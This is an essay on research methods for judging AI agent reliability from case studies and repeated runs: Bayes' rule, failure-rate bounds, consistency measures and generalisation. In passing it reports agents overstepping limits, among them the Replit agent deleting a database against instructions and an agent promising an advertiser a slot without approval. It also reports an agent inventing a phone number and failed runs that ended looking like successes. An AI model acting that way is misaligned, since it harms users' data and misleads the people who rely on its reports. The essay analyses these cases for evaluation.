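The OpenClaw agents had more than half of their credit left, so they did not fail because they ran out. This is a hoop test, which rules out an explanation if something it requires did not happen. A similar test counts against the idea that OpenClaw gave the agents no way to start over. They could create subagents with no record of the failed approaches, and they routinely created subagents for other jobs, but rarely to restart.

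The team traced the crashes to a conflict between OpenClaw and the cryptographic signatures that Anthropic attaches to its models' reasoning. This confirms that the software caused the crashes, but not that the crashes caused the rejections.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that the crashes probably made little difference, because one agent had nearly three times as many as the other and the papers were similarly poor. But the agent with more crashes also got the lower score. Both observations are weak evidence because they come from only two runs, on different questions and with different graders.

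Doubly decisive evidence is rare, but several weaker tests together can sometimes be as conclusive. Collier's example is the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a racehorse's trainer dies from a blow to the head. Hoop tests clear a man who had been lurking around the stables and rule out suicide. Several weaker clues then point to the one remaining suspect, the horse. This reasoning depends on listing every possible cause, which is hard for an AI system with so many parts.

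Collier also stresses that the strength of a test depends on the researcher's assumptions. Kirgis and colleagues contrast the failed papers with the App Store experiment, where a similar setup succeeded, and suggest that agents struggle with open-ended research in a way they don't with engineering. If the two projects relied on OpenClaw in similar ways, the comparison is a good argument against blaming it for the failures. But the app took 45 minutes of work followed by ten days of waiting, so it hardly tested whether OpenClaw could support days of continuous research.

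### Was the scaffold to blame?

The rerun in Codex provides better evidence, and a researcher can use Bayes' rule to estimate how much better. *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing* (Fairfield and Charman, 2017) gives step-by-step guidelines for applying the rule to qualitative evidence, where a probability is how strongly a reasonable person should believe something given limited information. The researcher starts with a prior, the probability of an explanation before seeing the new evidence, and then estimates how likely that evidence would be if the explanation were true and if it were false.

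Suppose we start with a 0.4 probability that OpenClaw was to blame for the TabPFN failure. If it was, switching to Codex should usually have helped, so we might put the chance of the same failures recurring at 0.2. If something else was to blame, we might put it at 0.8. The failures did recur, so the new probability that OpenClaw was to blame is:

(0.4 × 0.2) / (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.08 / 0.56 ≈ 0.14

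These numbers are illustrative and don't come from the study, but the prior is at least consistent with what the study's twelve collaborators thought beforehand. Kirgis and colleagues asked them whether a stronger scaffold could have prevented a failure to reach even a moderate standard. Three said yes, eight said maybe and one said no.

The 0.2 is easier to dispute. The Codex setup reused nearly all of the original instructions, so any fault in them would have carried over. The team also changed the model, and GPT-5.6 Sol could have failed for different reasons even if OpenClaw had limited Opus 4.8. Raising the 0.2 to 0.5 to allow for this roughly doubles the answer, to 0.29. The rerun is still evidence against blaming OpenClaw, but it is weaker evidence.

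Changing the model and the scaffold together would have been a bigger problem if the rerun had succeeded, because nobody could have told which change caused the success. Switching a single condition on and off within the same workflow avoids this.

A low probability for OpenClaw doesn't mean a high probability for the model, because the remaining 0.86 covers every other explanation, including the instructions, the time limit, the difficulty of the question and the graders' preferences. For example, the agents had to produce a paper and had no option to give up, which Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge may have led the TabPFN agent to write up a negative result.

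The calculation also treats the explanations as mutually exclusive, but several could be true together, as Collier emphasises in a 2019 addendum. The team had required the agents to explore for 48 hours before writing, but the scaffold allowed a subagent to waive the rule if it judged the exploration sufficient. The Personas agent stopped exploring after five hours, and its poor judgment and the rule's loophole may both have contributed.

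### What the logs leave out

Most of this evidence comes from logs, and the team behind the shadow evaluations spent more than a hundred hours on them, according to AI as Normal Technology. Logs of long tasks can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, too many for people to read in full, and Kapoor and colleagues warn that even automated analysis may miss important behaviour. They have released their App Store logs partly so that others can look for what they missed.

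Reviewers may also notice what they expect to find, and Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their own reading. Outsiders can check only some of their work because the team withheld the detailed logs for the TabPFN paper, which was still unpublished when the study came out. The team also chose the TabPFN question for the rerun.

Even reading the logs in full wouldn't answer every question about causes. Logs show what an agent did under the instructions it had, but not what it would have done under others, and the reasoning an agent writes down may leave out something that influenced it. Kapoor and colleagues therefore can't say for sure whether telling the agent about the evaluation led it to invent the phone number.

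The same limitation helps explain why coauthors with the same logs from the shadow evaluations couldn't settle whether the agents lacked creativity or had become locked into early conclusions. Researchers don't agree on exactly what these terms mean, and both explanations predict the pattern in the logs, where the agents gave up their best ideas early and then made only small changes.

One way to separate the explanations would be to give the question to a fresh agent that knew nothing of the earlier conclusions. The fresh agent should do better if the first was locked into its earlier conclusions, but should get stuck in much the same way if the model lacks creativity. The agents could have tried this by restarting with a new subagent, but they rarely did, so the logs contain little evidence to settle the disagreement.

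## What a run of successes or failures says about a failure rate

Even if we know what caused an outcome, we don't know how often it would happen. A single success or failure shows only that such an outcome is possible.

### Runs without a failure

Suppose an agent fails each run with probability f, and that the runs are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds on the next. The chance of n successes in a row is then (1 − f)^n. If f is large, a long clean record would take a lot of luck. Setting the chance of that luck at 5 percent and solving for f gives an upper limit on the failure rate:

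f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When all n runs succeed, we can calculate an upper limit that the failure rate is below with 95 percent confidence. If the true rate were higher than this limit, fewer than 5 percent of series of n runs would be free of failures. From about 20 runs upwards, 3/n is a good approximation of the limit, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Runs, all successful | Upper limit on the failure rate | 3/n |
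|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | No use |
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 299 | Just under 1% | 1.0% |

A team needs 299 runs without a failure to conclude with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 percent. A test that allows one failure needs 473 runs. A user whose first session fails can conclude, at the same confidence level, only that the failure rate is above 5 percent.

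The limit is the highest failure rate consistent with the record, and the true rate may be far lower. An agent with 20 clean runs might fail only once in 1,000, but 20 runs are too few to show that.

The formula also works only if the team counts every run. An agent that fails one run in five has about a 69 percent chance of producing 20 straight successes somewhere in 500 runs. A team that reported only this streak would put the failure rate below 14 percent when it is 20 percent.

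A run counts as clean only if someone would have noticed a failure. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave agents 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or processing a refund, and compared the resulting records with the correct ones. In 67 percent of nearly 80,000 failed attempts, the agent took an action meant to change a record, its last tool call returned no error, and it ended the conversation normally. A user who read only the closing message could easily have mistaken these attempts for successes. If a team notices only one failure in three, 299 runs that look clean put the failure rate below 3 percent rather than below 1 percent.

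### When runs are not independent

Repeating one task many times measures an agent's reliability on that task, not on tasks in general. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that in repeated tests of an agent running a Claude Sonnet model, differences between tasks accounted for 78 percent of the variation in results, and differences between repeats of the same task accounted for 22 percent.

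If a team runs each task m times, for n runs in total, a standard formula treats them as equivalent to about n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent runs for estimating the average over all tasks. Here ρ is the share of variation that lies between tasks. With ρ at 0.78, five runs of each of 20 tasks are equivalent to about 24 independent runs, not 100. If none of the 100 runs failed, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 12 percent instead of 3.

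Sessions can also share a cause of failure. An outage at the model's provider stops every session running at the time, and an error in a project's instruction file affects every session that reads it. Sessions from one workflow share its code, tools and people, so even thousands of them may provide less information than the same number of independent sessions.

The same problem arises when a team adds a second agent to check the first. If each agent misses 5 percent of errors, independently of the other, both miss only one error in 400. But Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents running the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying their failure rates underestimates how often both miss an error.

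Before calculating a failure rate, a team has to decide what counts as one attempt. Pan and colleagues stress that turning a count of failures into a rate requires recording the exposure, such as the number of tasks, hours of work or tool calls. Carlini's compiler took nearly 2,000 sessions, but it counts as one attempt when estimating how often agents can finish a compiler.

### Two agents with the same average

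An average success rate hides whether an agent fails the same tasks every time or different ones. Two measures with confusingly similar names help to separate these cases. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. For a task on which the agent succeeds with probability p, and with independent runs:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

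Researchers calculate pass@k and pass^k for each task and then average over tasks. Pass@k measures capability and rises with k, while pass^k measures repeatability and falls with k.

Rabanser and colleagues use another measure, outcome consistency, which averages (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the agent's probability of solving a given task. A task scores 0 if the agent solves it half the time and 1 if the agent always solves it or always fails.

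Suppose two agents each average an 80 percent success rate. One is erratic and has an 80 percent chance of solving each task. The other is predictable and always solves the same four tasks in five, but never the fifth.

| | Erratic agent | Predictable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Pass@5 | Nearly 1 | 0.80 |
| Pass^5 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.36 | 1 |

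If we run each task once, both agents solve about 80 percent of the tasks, and the results don't show which agent we have. A failed task might be one the agent never solves or one it would solve on the next try. Outcome consistency can't distinguish them either, because with a single run the observed p is always 0 or 1, so every agent gets a perfect consistency score.

Running each task again starts to distinguish the two agents. Two runs of the same task have the same result with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 68 percent for the erratic agent and 100 percent for the predictable one. With only a few runs per task, however, chance makes the erratic agent's results on some tasks look more consistent than they are. With five runs per task, its measured outcome consistency would average about 0.49 instead of 0.36.

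Li and colleagues ran each of their 507 tasks 20 times. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 58 percent of runs and Kimi-K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on 57 percent, so someone who tried each task once would have rated them about equal. But GPT-6 Astra solved 231 tasks every time and never solved 147, while Kimi-K3 solved only 68 every time and never solved 31.

Li and colleagues estimate pass^20 at 47 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 18 percent for Kimi-K3, while the models solved 46 and 13 percent of tasks, respectively, in all 20 runs. The estimates are higher because they raise each task's observed success rate to the twentieth power, so a task with 19 successes contributes 0.36 instead of 0. The simulated customers also varied their wording from run to run, so the results partly measure robustness to wording as well as consistency.

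A model's overall score can stay the same even when its results on individual tasks change. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on customer-management software, Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 480 of 555 tasks in each of two successive rounds, but 15 tasks went from pass to fail and 15 from fail to pass.

Which agent is better depends on how someone plans to use it. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each attempted every software task five times. Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-6 Astra earned full credit in all five runs on 15 tasks, compared with nine for Opus 5.5. A developer with a good test suite can run Opus 5.5 several times and keep whatever passes. Someone who can't check the result, or can't undo it, is better off with GPT-6 Astra.

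A published success could come from a task the agent always passes or from one it passes only sometimes. In the tests that *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* describes, the agent passed 24 tasks at least once in five runs but only 12 of them every time. The reported percentages imply that it passed the other 12 about twice in five tries on average. A success picked at random from these tests would therefore have about a 70 percent chance of coming from a task the agent passed every time. A single success is thus some evidence that the agent can repeat it on the same task, but a case study with one run can't show whether the agent passes that task reliably.

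### Fifteen models on repeated tasks

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used the 165 tasks of GAIA, which require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. They also used 26 simulated airline customer service tasks from τ-bench, with answer keys that other researchers had verified. The agents attempted every task five times.

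The team also rephrased each task's instructions in five ways, made tools fail at random 20 percent of the time, and changed details such as field names and date formats. After each task, it asked the agent how confident it was, and a language model checked the record for broken rules. Where possible, the team turned off the deliberate randomness in how a model chooses words. Results still varied, perhaps because of small rounding differences that depend on how busy the servers are.

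Outcome consistency was low across all the models, and newer models weren't reliably better on both benchmarks. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, and their costs varied widely, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task, so their runs can vary more.

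Most agents coped well with failing tools and changed formats, but many did worse when the instructions were reworded. Rewording caused more trouble on GAIA than on τ-bench, where an agent has only a few valid actions to choose from. On GAIA, a slightly different reading of the question can lead to an entirely different web search. A case study that uses only one wording of the instructions can't detect this weakness.

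Predictability improved in that newer models' stated confidence came closer to their actual success rate, most clearly in Anthropic's Claude models. This would give a user a better idea of how many answers to distrust. But on GAIA, stated confidence had not become noticeably better at distinguishing wrong answers from right ones, so the user would not have a better idea of which answers to distrust.

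Newer models also broke fewer rules on τ-bench. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, and severe violations were rare. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1 percent.

The overall score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. But how far it lags behind capability may depend on the researchers' choices. They tested agents on only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, and used a language model to judge safety. They acknowledge that other researchers could reasonably define the measures differently, and that turning off randomness may have made the agents look more consistent than they would be in normal use.

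### Repeated runs of newer models

All 15 of those models are now at least one generation old. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on 100 simulated working days in jobs such as auditing and customer service. Language models play the agent's colleagues, and the agent has to do routine work without making decisions or promises that are someone else's to make. It passes only if it meets every requirement. The table shows five models at their highest tested level of reasoning, with three runs per task.

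| Model | Passed on a single run | Passed at least once | Passed all three times | Two runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 68% | 84% | 50% | 77% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57% | 81% | 36% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55% | 69% | 40% | 81% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50% | 61% | 40% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47% | 71% | 24% | 69% |

If GPT-6.2 Astra had the same 68 percent chance on every task, it would pass about 32 percent of tasks all three times and 97 percent at least once. It actually passed 50 percent all three times and 84 percent at least once, which puts it between the erratic agent and the predictable one. In one task, it played a television programming director who had to rearrange the schedule. It did everything right on one run, but on the other two it offered an advertiser a new slot before the sales manager had agreed. A case study of only the successful run would have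 missed this mistake.

GPT-6.2 Astra is more capable than GPT-6 Astra but less consistent. From the older model to the newer one, the share of tasks never passed fell from 39 to 16 percent, while the share passed only sometimes rose from 21 to 34 percent. Outcome consistency, calculated from the agreement between runs, fell from 0.72 to about 0.55. Few users would prefer the older model, since the share of tasks passed every time also rose. An agent that always fails scores high on outcome consistency, so the measure is useful only alongside the success rate.

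These percentages don't apply to office work in general, because Barres and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed. Many of the differences between models are also within the margin of error. GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate of passing all three times could plausibly be anywhere from 40 to 60 percent. The language model that graded the runs tended to be lenient, so the real pass rates may be lower.

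Newer models do better on very simple questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 544 prompts that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in groups of four close variants, and the main score is the probability that a model answers all four correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in all. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92 percent, up from GPT-6 Astra's 83 percent.

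Small differences in accuracy grow when every answer has to be right. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8 percent of individual answers right and Claude Opus 5.5 got 91.2 percent, but the gap widened from about 7 points to 29 when all 16 answers in a set had to be right. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were independent and equally likely on every prompt, it would get all 16 right 70 percent of the time. It did much better because its errors were concentrated in a few prompts that it got wrong almost every time.

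Kelly and colleagues attribute roughly half of the average model's shortfall to prompts it always failed and half to prompts it failed only sometimes. A model that failed one prompt was only slightly more likely to fail its close variants, so a model's result on one version of a question is little evidence of how it will do on the others. Like Barres and colleagues, they selected prompts that at least one model had failed, so their scores exaggerate how often models fail at simple tasks.

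### Rare and severe failures

Even 20 runs of every task would usually miss a rare disaster. If an agent deletes important data once in 1,000 runs on average, the chance of it happening at least once is 2 percent in 20 runs, 26 percent in 299 runs, and 95 percent in about 3,000 runs.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that tests like theirs could have revealed the weakness behind the Replit database deletion before release. This is plausible if the agent often ignored instructions like the one it violated in that incident. If it did so only once in 1,000 runs, five runs of each of 26 tasks would miss the problem 88 percent of the time.

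Aviation has the same difficulty on a larger scale. Its target for catastrophic failures is less than one per billion flight hours, and demonstrating that through flight hours alone would take about three billion hours without a catastrophe. Engineers instead analyse how each part could fail and test parts under extreme conditions. Pan and colleagues recommend similar methods for AI, including hostile inputs and deliberate errors that make rare failures appear sooner. Such tests are good for finding ways an agent can fail, but testers can use them to estimate the failure rate in ordinary use only if they know how much the added stress raised that rate.

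A single severe failure can still change a decision. Suppose an agent saves a company $20 per session but could destroy data worth $500,000. It is worth using only if this happens less than once in 25,000 sessions, and showing that with 95 percent confidence would take about 75,000 sessions without such a loss. A team with 1,000 clean sessions can rule out only rates above about one in 330. The team's good record is therefore little reason to dismiss a report that the same agent deleted another company's database.

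The team can also reduce the damage instead of collecting more evidence. If tested backups limit the loss to $500, the agent is worth using as long as it fails less than once in 25 sessions, and 74 clean sessions are enough to show that. Removing the agent's permission to delete data may cost even less. One well-documented incident justifies precautions this cheap, even though nobody knows how often it would happen again. If the only remedy were to give up the agent, the company would need an estimate of the failure rate, which one incident can't provide.

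## Generalizing from one workflow to others

A team can measure an agent's failure rate precisely in one workflow and still know little about the rate in others, which have different tasks, tools, data and people. Social scientists who study a single revolution, city or company face the same difficulty, and they have argued for decades about what one case can show about others.

### The argument over single cases

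In 1966 the psychologist Donald Campbell and a coauthor wrote that studies of one group, observed once, were "of almost no scientific value". By 1975 Campbell had changed his mind, describing "an extreme oscillation away from my earlier dogmatic disparagement of case studies". *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) quotes both passages.

Campbell had come to think that one case can contain many tests. A researcher who knows a place well and has a theory about one striking feature of it can work out what else should be true there if the theory is right, and will drop the theory if most of those predictions fail. Campbell noted that conscientious researchers often end up with no explanation that satisfies them, which would be unlikely if a single case could fit any theory.

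The political scientists King, Keohane and Verba argue in *Designing Social Inquiry* (1994) that one observation can rarely test a general claim. Most outcomes have several possible causes, which a single observation can't separate. The observation may also be mistaken, and chance can produce a surprising result even when the claim is broadly true. All three problems affect AI agents. The scaffold rather than the model may have caused a failure, a run that looks successful may have failed, and the same agent may do better on the next try.

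But they object to relying on a single observation, and a single case usually contains many. Someone studying India can compare its states or villages, and a team with thousands of logged sessions can test whether its agent fails more often in long sessions than in short ones. King and colleagues add that the process being studied must take place within the smaller units. Comparing local councils can't explain why governments develop nuclear weapons, and a company that kept its coding agent can't learn why other companies gave theirs up by comparing its own sessions.

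King and colleagues are close to the later Campbell on this point, but others still found their approach too narrow. *Case Studies and the Statistical Worldview* (2003) objects that they treat every researcher as a kind of statistician, and so can't explain why people sometimes consider a single case important.

Flyvbjerg gives the strongest defence of single-case studies. He lists five "misunderstandings" about case studies: that general knowledge is worth more than knowledge of particular cases, that nobody can generalise from one case, that case studies can suggest hypotheses but not test them, that they tend to confirm what the researcher already believed, and that they are hard to summarise into general theories.

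Some of his replies apply to AI better than others. He argues that knowledge of particular cases is valuable partly because the study of human affairs has produced no predictive theories. An AI agent, unlike a city, can attempt the same job again under the same conditions, so AI researchers have less reason to settle for one case. He answers the charge of bias by saying that people who do close case studies usually report that the case forced them to change their minds. The evidence for this is mostly the researchers' own reports, but it did happen in the shadow evaluations, where the agents handled the engineering better than most collaborators had predicted.

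Flyvbjerg illustrates how one case can support a general conclusion with a classic demonstration in which a piece of lead and a feather fall at the same speed in a vacuum tube. Because the two materials are so different, the result very probably holds for everything in between. This argument works because gravity acts the same way every time. An agent may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, so a single well-chosen run is much weaker evidence.

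### Statistical and analytic generalisation

The methodologist Robert Yin distinguishes two kinds of generalisation. Statistical generalisation goes from a sample to a population, for example from an agent's results on 500 randomly chosen coding projects to the share of all coding projects it would finish. Analytic generalisation goes from a case to a theory. In a passage that the evaluation website BetterEvaluation quotes, Yin says that researchers can use case studies, like experiments, to develop a theory but not to estimate how common something is in a population.

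In analytic generalisation, according to an encyclopedia entry by Yin, the researcher first shows how the findings bear on a theory, then applies the theory to other situations where similar events might occur. For example, Carlini's sixteen agents all got stuck on the same bugs until he found a way to have them work on different ones. One theory that fits is that extra agents stop helping when nobody can divide the work into parts that each agent can check alone. If that theory holds elsewhere, sixteen agents would do little better than one at fixing, say, a single fault that brings down a whole payment system.

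The second step produces a prediction, which someone still has to test. Researchers can also easily state a theory so loosely that no case could count against it. The political scientist John Gerring makes this complaint about studies that mainly conclude that "ideas matter" or "institutions matter" (*Techniques for Choosing Cases* and the chapter before it, 2007). Such studies show that ideas or institutions mattered in one case, but don't specify where else they should matter or how much. The claim that "agents need good feedback" has the same fault. Gerring also asks researchers to state which population a claim covers, because a claim about an unspecified population can't be shown to be wrong.

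### Crucial cases

In 1975 the political scientist Harry Eckstein argued that one case can test a theory if the researcher chooses it well. His ideal was a crucial case, which must fit the theory closely if anyone is to believe the theory at all. Most researchers use a weaker version that relies on how likely the predicted outcome was beforehand:

- In a most-likely case, everything points to the outcome that the theory predicts. If the outcome doesn't occur even there, the theory is in trouble.
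- In a least-likely case, everything except the theory points the other way. If the predicted outcome occurs anyway, it should also occur in easier conditions. Gerring credits the political scientist Jack Levy with calling this the "Sinatra inference", after the song about making it in New York.

Flyvbjerg gives the example of a clinic that wanted to know whether organic solvents damage workers' brains. It picked a workplace that followed all the safety rules. If the clinic found damage there, workers at more careless firms were probably suffering it too.

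Bayes' rule shows why such cases are more informative. Suppose we are 50 percent confident that an agent can handle most of a company's software maintenance, and then watch it attempt one job. The probabilities in the middle columns are invented.

| Result | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if the claim is false | New confidence in the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds at an easy job | 95% | 80% | 54% |
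| Fails at an easy job | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| Succeeds at a hard job | 60% | 10% | 86% |
| Fails at a hard job | 40% | 90% | 31% |

Success at an easy job barely changes our confidence, while success at a hard one raises it to 86 percent. We learn more from a failure when the job is easy.

Gerring argues that a single case can disprove a theory more easily than it can confirm one, if the theory allows no exceptions. Political scientists once held that a country with deep, overlapping social divisions could not be stable, and Arend Lijphart's study of the Netherlands, which was both divided and peaceful, was strong evidence against this. Confirming a theory with one case takes an unusually precise prediction, and few claims about AI agents are that precise. Einstein's theory of relativity, for example, predicted how far stars near the sun would appear to shift during the solar eclipse of 1919,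 and no rival theory predicted the same shift.

### Knowing what is hard for a model

Calling a case "most likely" or "least likely" requires knowing in advance what is easy and what is hard. Flyvbjerg got this wrong in his own best-known study. He chose Aalborg because he believed rational urban planning was stronger there than anywhere else in Denmark. If planning gave way to political power even in Aalborg, it would probably give way everywhere. Halfway through, he realised that the local Chamber of Industry and Commerce was also far more powerful than its counterparts elsewhere, so the city was no longer an easy case for planning.

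The same mistake is easier to make with AI, because tasks that are hard for people are often easy for a model, and the reverse. Writing a compiler takes a skilled engineer a long time, so Claude's C compiler looks like a least-likely case for the claim that agents can build large software systems. The task was hard for models when Carlini tried it, as the previous version of Claude had failed. But the agents had a published standard, thousands of tests and a trusted compiler to check against. The project is therefore a demanding test of whether agents can keep working productively for two weeks, but it barely tests whether they can cope with the vague requirements and missing tests that are common in ordinary software work.

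The vinext project has the same weakness. In February 2026 an engineer at Cloudflare used Claude to rebuild Next.js, a popular toolkit for making websites, in about a week and for roughly $1,100. The new version covered 94 percent of the original's programming interface. But Kapoor and colleagues point out that Next.js was well specified and came with test suites, and that an existing tool, Vite, supplied much of the functionality. We would have learned more from a failure under those conditions than we did from the success.

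Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempt at the video game Pokémon Red, which Anthropic broadcast in February 2025, is an obvious candidate for a most-likely case that went wrong. Most children can finish the game in around 25 hours, but the model spent about 80 hours stuck in one part of it. This refutes the claim that the model could do whatever an ordinary child can. It doesn't show that the model was bad at planning, because the game may have been hard for it for other reasons, such as having to work from images of the screen. Kapoor and colleagues cite an early-2026 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the tasks agents could manage by looking at a screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those they could manage through text.

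Success is much weaker evidence when we don't know how hard the job was for the agent. In the table above, success at a hard job raised our confidence from 50 to 86 percent. If there is an even chance that the job was easy, the same success raises it only to 63 percent.

It helps to judge a job's difficulty by the agent's own record. If an agent has succeeded in 19 of its last 20 attempts at similar jobs, the next one is easy for that agent, whatever a human engineer thinks of it. But which jobs count as similar also depends on the model. Kelly and colleagues found that a model's results can differ even between close variants of a simple question.

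### Typical, extreme and deviant cases

Gerring describes nine ways of choosing a case, including several that don't depend on difficulty. A typical case is one that a general pattern explains well, an extreme case has an unusually high or low value of something the researcher cares about, and a deviant case departs from what a general pattern predicts. Each definition compares the case with a wider population, so a researcher has to know about that population to apply it.

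The App Store experiment could be a typical case. Kapoor and colleagues left the scaffold, OpenClaw, mostly on its default settings so the results would reflect what an ordinary user could expect. But they spent eight hours preparing and did two dry runs first, which few ordinary users would do. It is also unknown whether the app and Apple's response to it were typical, because nobody has published a record of other agents' submissions.

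Cursor's browser is an extreme case. It involved hundreds of agents and about three billion tokens, and Kapoor and colleagues estimate that it cost between $10,000 and $50,000, while some comparable experiments cost under $100. Flyvbjerg recommends extreme cases because they often activate more of the underlying causes, and the browser supports his argument. At first all the agents had equal status, and only two or three did effective work until the team introduced a hierarchy. Someone running three agents might never have noticed the problem. The result also supports the idea, suggested by the compiler, that extra agents help little until someone divides the work. But we can't infer from one case how often large groups of agents fail this way.

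Project Vend fits the definition of a deviant case only loosely. Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's office from 2025, setting prices, managing stock and dealing with customers. The shop lost a substantial amount of money, partly because Claude gave excessive discounts. This is surprising only to someone who expects a model that writes good software to manage a small shop well too. Gerring advises asking what general pattern a deviant case deviates from, and here the pattern was an informal expectation that nobody had quantified.

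Researchers study a deviant case to find a factor that the general pattern left out. In the shop, that factor may have been customers who try to talk the agent into things, which a coding agent rarely faces. A later phase of the project offers some support for this. With newer models the shop made a weekly profit, but staff from The Wall Street Journal still persuaded the agent to give away stock. Researchers would need to study other agents that deal with the public to find out whether persuasive customers explain failures elsewhere.

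### What thousands of sessions are worth

None of these ways of choosing a case produces a failure rate for other workflows. One of the 2026 complaints about Claude Code drew on 6,852 logged sessions, but how much we can infer about other workflows from even a log that large depends on how much workflows differ.

Let σ² be the total variance in outcomes across sessions from all workflows, and let ρ be the share of it that lies between workflows, with the rest lying between sessions of the same workflow. If we pick one workflow at random and average m of its sessions, the variance of that average, as an estimate for all workflows, is:

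σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/m)

Adding sessions shrinks the second term but leaves the first untouched. An average of n fully independent sessions, each from a different workflow, would have a variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent sessions that the log is worth:

n = m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

This is the earlier formula for repeated runs of the same task, with workflows in place of tasks. As m grows, n approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it.

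| Share of variation between workflows (ρ) | 10 sessions are worth | 100 sessions are worth | 6,852 sessions are worth | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 99 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 17 | 19.9 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

If ρ, the correlation between sessions from the same workflow, is 0.2, the 6,852 sessions provide about as much information as five independent ones, and the first 100 provide nearly all of it. Ten sessions from each of 20 randomly chosen workflows, or 200 in all, would provide about as much as 71 independent sessions.

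Five independent observations are very few. In a computer simulation, Gerring drew 500 random samples of 1,000 cases each, and every sample's average was close to the true one. When he drew samples of five cases, many of the averages were far off.

The same log can still be excellent evidence about the workflow it came from. Suppose the agent failed in 10 percent of the 6,852 sessions. If sessions within the workflow are independent, the team knows its own failure rate to within about 0.7 percentage points. But if 10 percent is also the average across all workflows and ρ is 0.2, failure rates vary across workflows with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. Many teams would hardly ever see a failure, while others would see one in three or four sessions.

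Calculating ρ requires comparing several workflows, so a single-workflow study cannot estimate it. Estimates from elsewhere may not apply. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, for example, reports a figure of 0.78, but this describes differences between the tasks in one set of tests. Someone who treats thousands of sessions from one team as independent observations is in effect assuming that ρ is zero, meaning that the agent fails equally often in every workflow.

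The formula also assumes that someone picked the workflow at random. People usually publish a log because something went notably well or badly. In those cases, even "about five" is too generous, and adding more sessions can't correct for the selection bias.

### Findings that carry over and findings that don't

A mechanism (an account of how an outcome came about) can carry over to other workflows because it indicates where else to expect the same outcome. *Drawing Contingent Generalizations from Case Studies* (Bennett, 2022) compares two extremes. In the first, a voter whose party and opinions all favour one candidate votes for the other, and explains that the other candidate is a sister-in-law. This explanation is convincing but applies to very few voters. In the second, Charles Darwin studied several species of birds and arrived at a theory that should apply to every living thing.

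Some findings about agents apply only to a particular setup. The crashes in the shadow evaluations came from a conflict between OpenClaw and Anthropic's models, so they were a concern for anyone using that combination before the bug was fixed, but not for someone using Codex. Other findings might apply much more widely. The App Store agent invented a phone number after the team told it that they would count avoidable requests for help. If the instruction caused the invention, agents that fill in tax forms or medical records under similar instructions may do the same. One run can't confirm the cause, so for now the finding justifies checking such forms but doesn't support a general claim.

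Good evidence about a mechanism can justify acting on a single case. Bennett describes Emily Whitehead, a child with leukaemia who received an experimental treatment in 2012 and within days was close to death. Her doctors found one inflammatory protein at 1,000 times its normal level and gave her a drug that blocks it, and she recovered quickly. Her recovery was much stronger evidence than survival alone would have been, because the doctors had measured the protein and knew what the drug did. A developer who finds a fault in an agent's log, removes the suspected cause and sees the fault disappear has the same kind of evidence.

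A single case can also refute a claim that something always or never happens, even when the claim extends beyond that case's workflow. If the reports are accurate, the Replit incident refutes the claim that agents never delete data against instructions, and the App Store experiment refutes the claim that no agent can get an app through Apple's review. However, people tend to retreat from "never" to "rarely" when someone produces an exception, and a single case is little evidence of whether something is rare.

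Failure rates from one workflow don't carry over to others, for the reasons in the clustering formula, and neither do rankings of models. Kapoor and colleagues warn that in open-world evaluations, results can vary more between runs of one agent than between agents. With enough sessions, a team can still learn which model works better for it, but the other model may work better for another team. In ExpertCrowd-SWE, for instance, the better choice between two models depended on whether the user could check the results and retry.

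### Applying a finding to a similar workflow

A reader who applies someone else's case to their own work is reasoning by analogy. King and colleagues say that an analogy is only as good as the match between the two cases, and that several cases, even imperfectly matched ones, are usually a better guide than the closest one alone. A team choosing a coding agent would learn more from five accounts by various kinds of firms than from one account by its nearest competitor.

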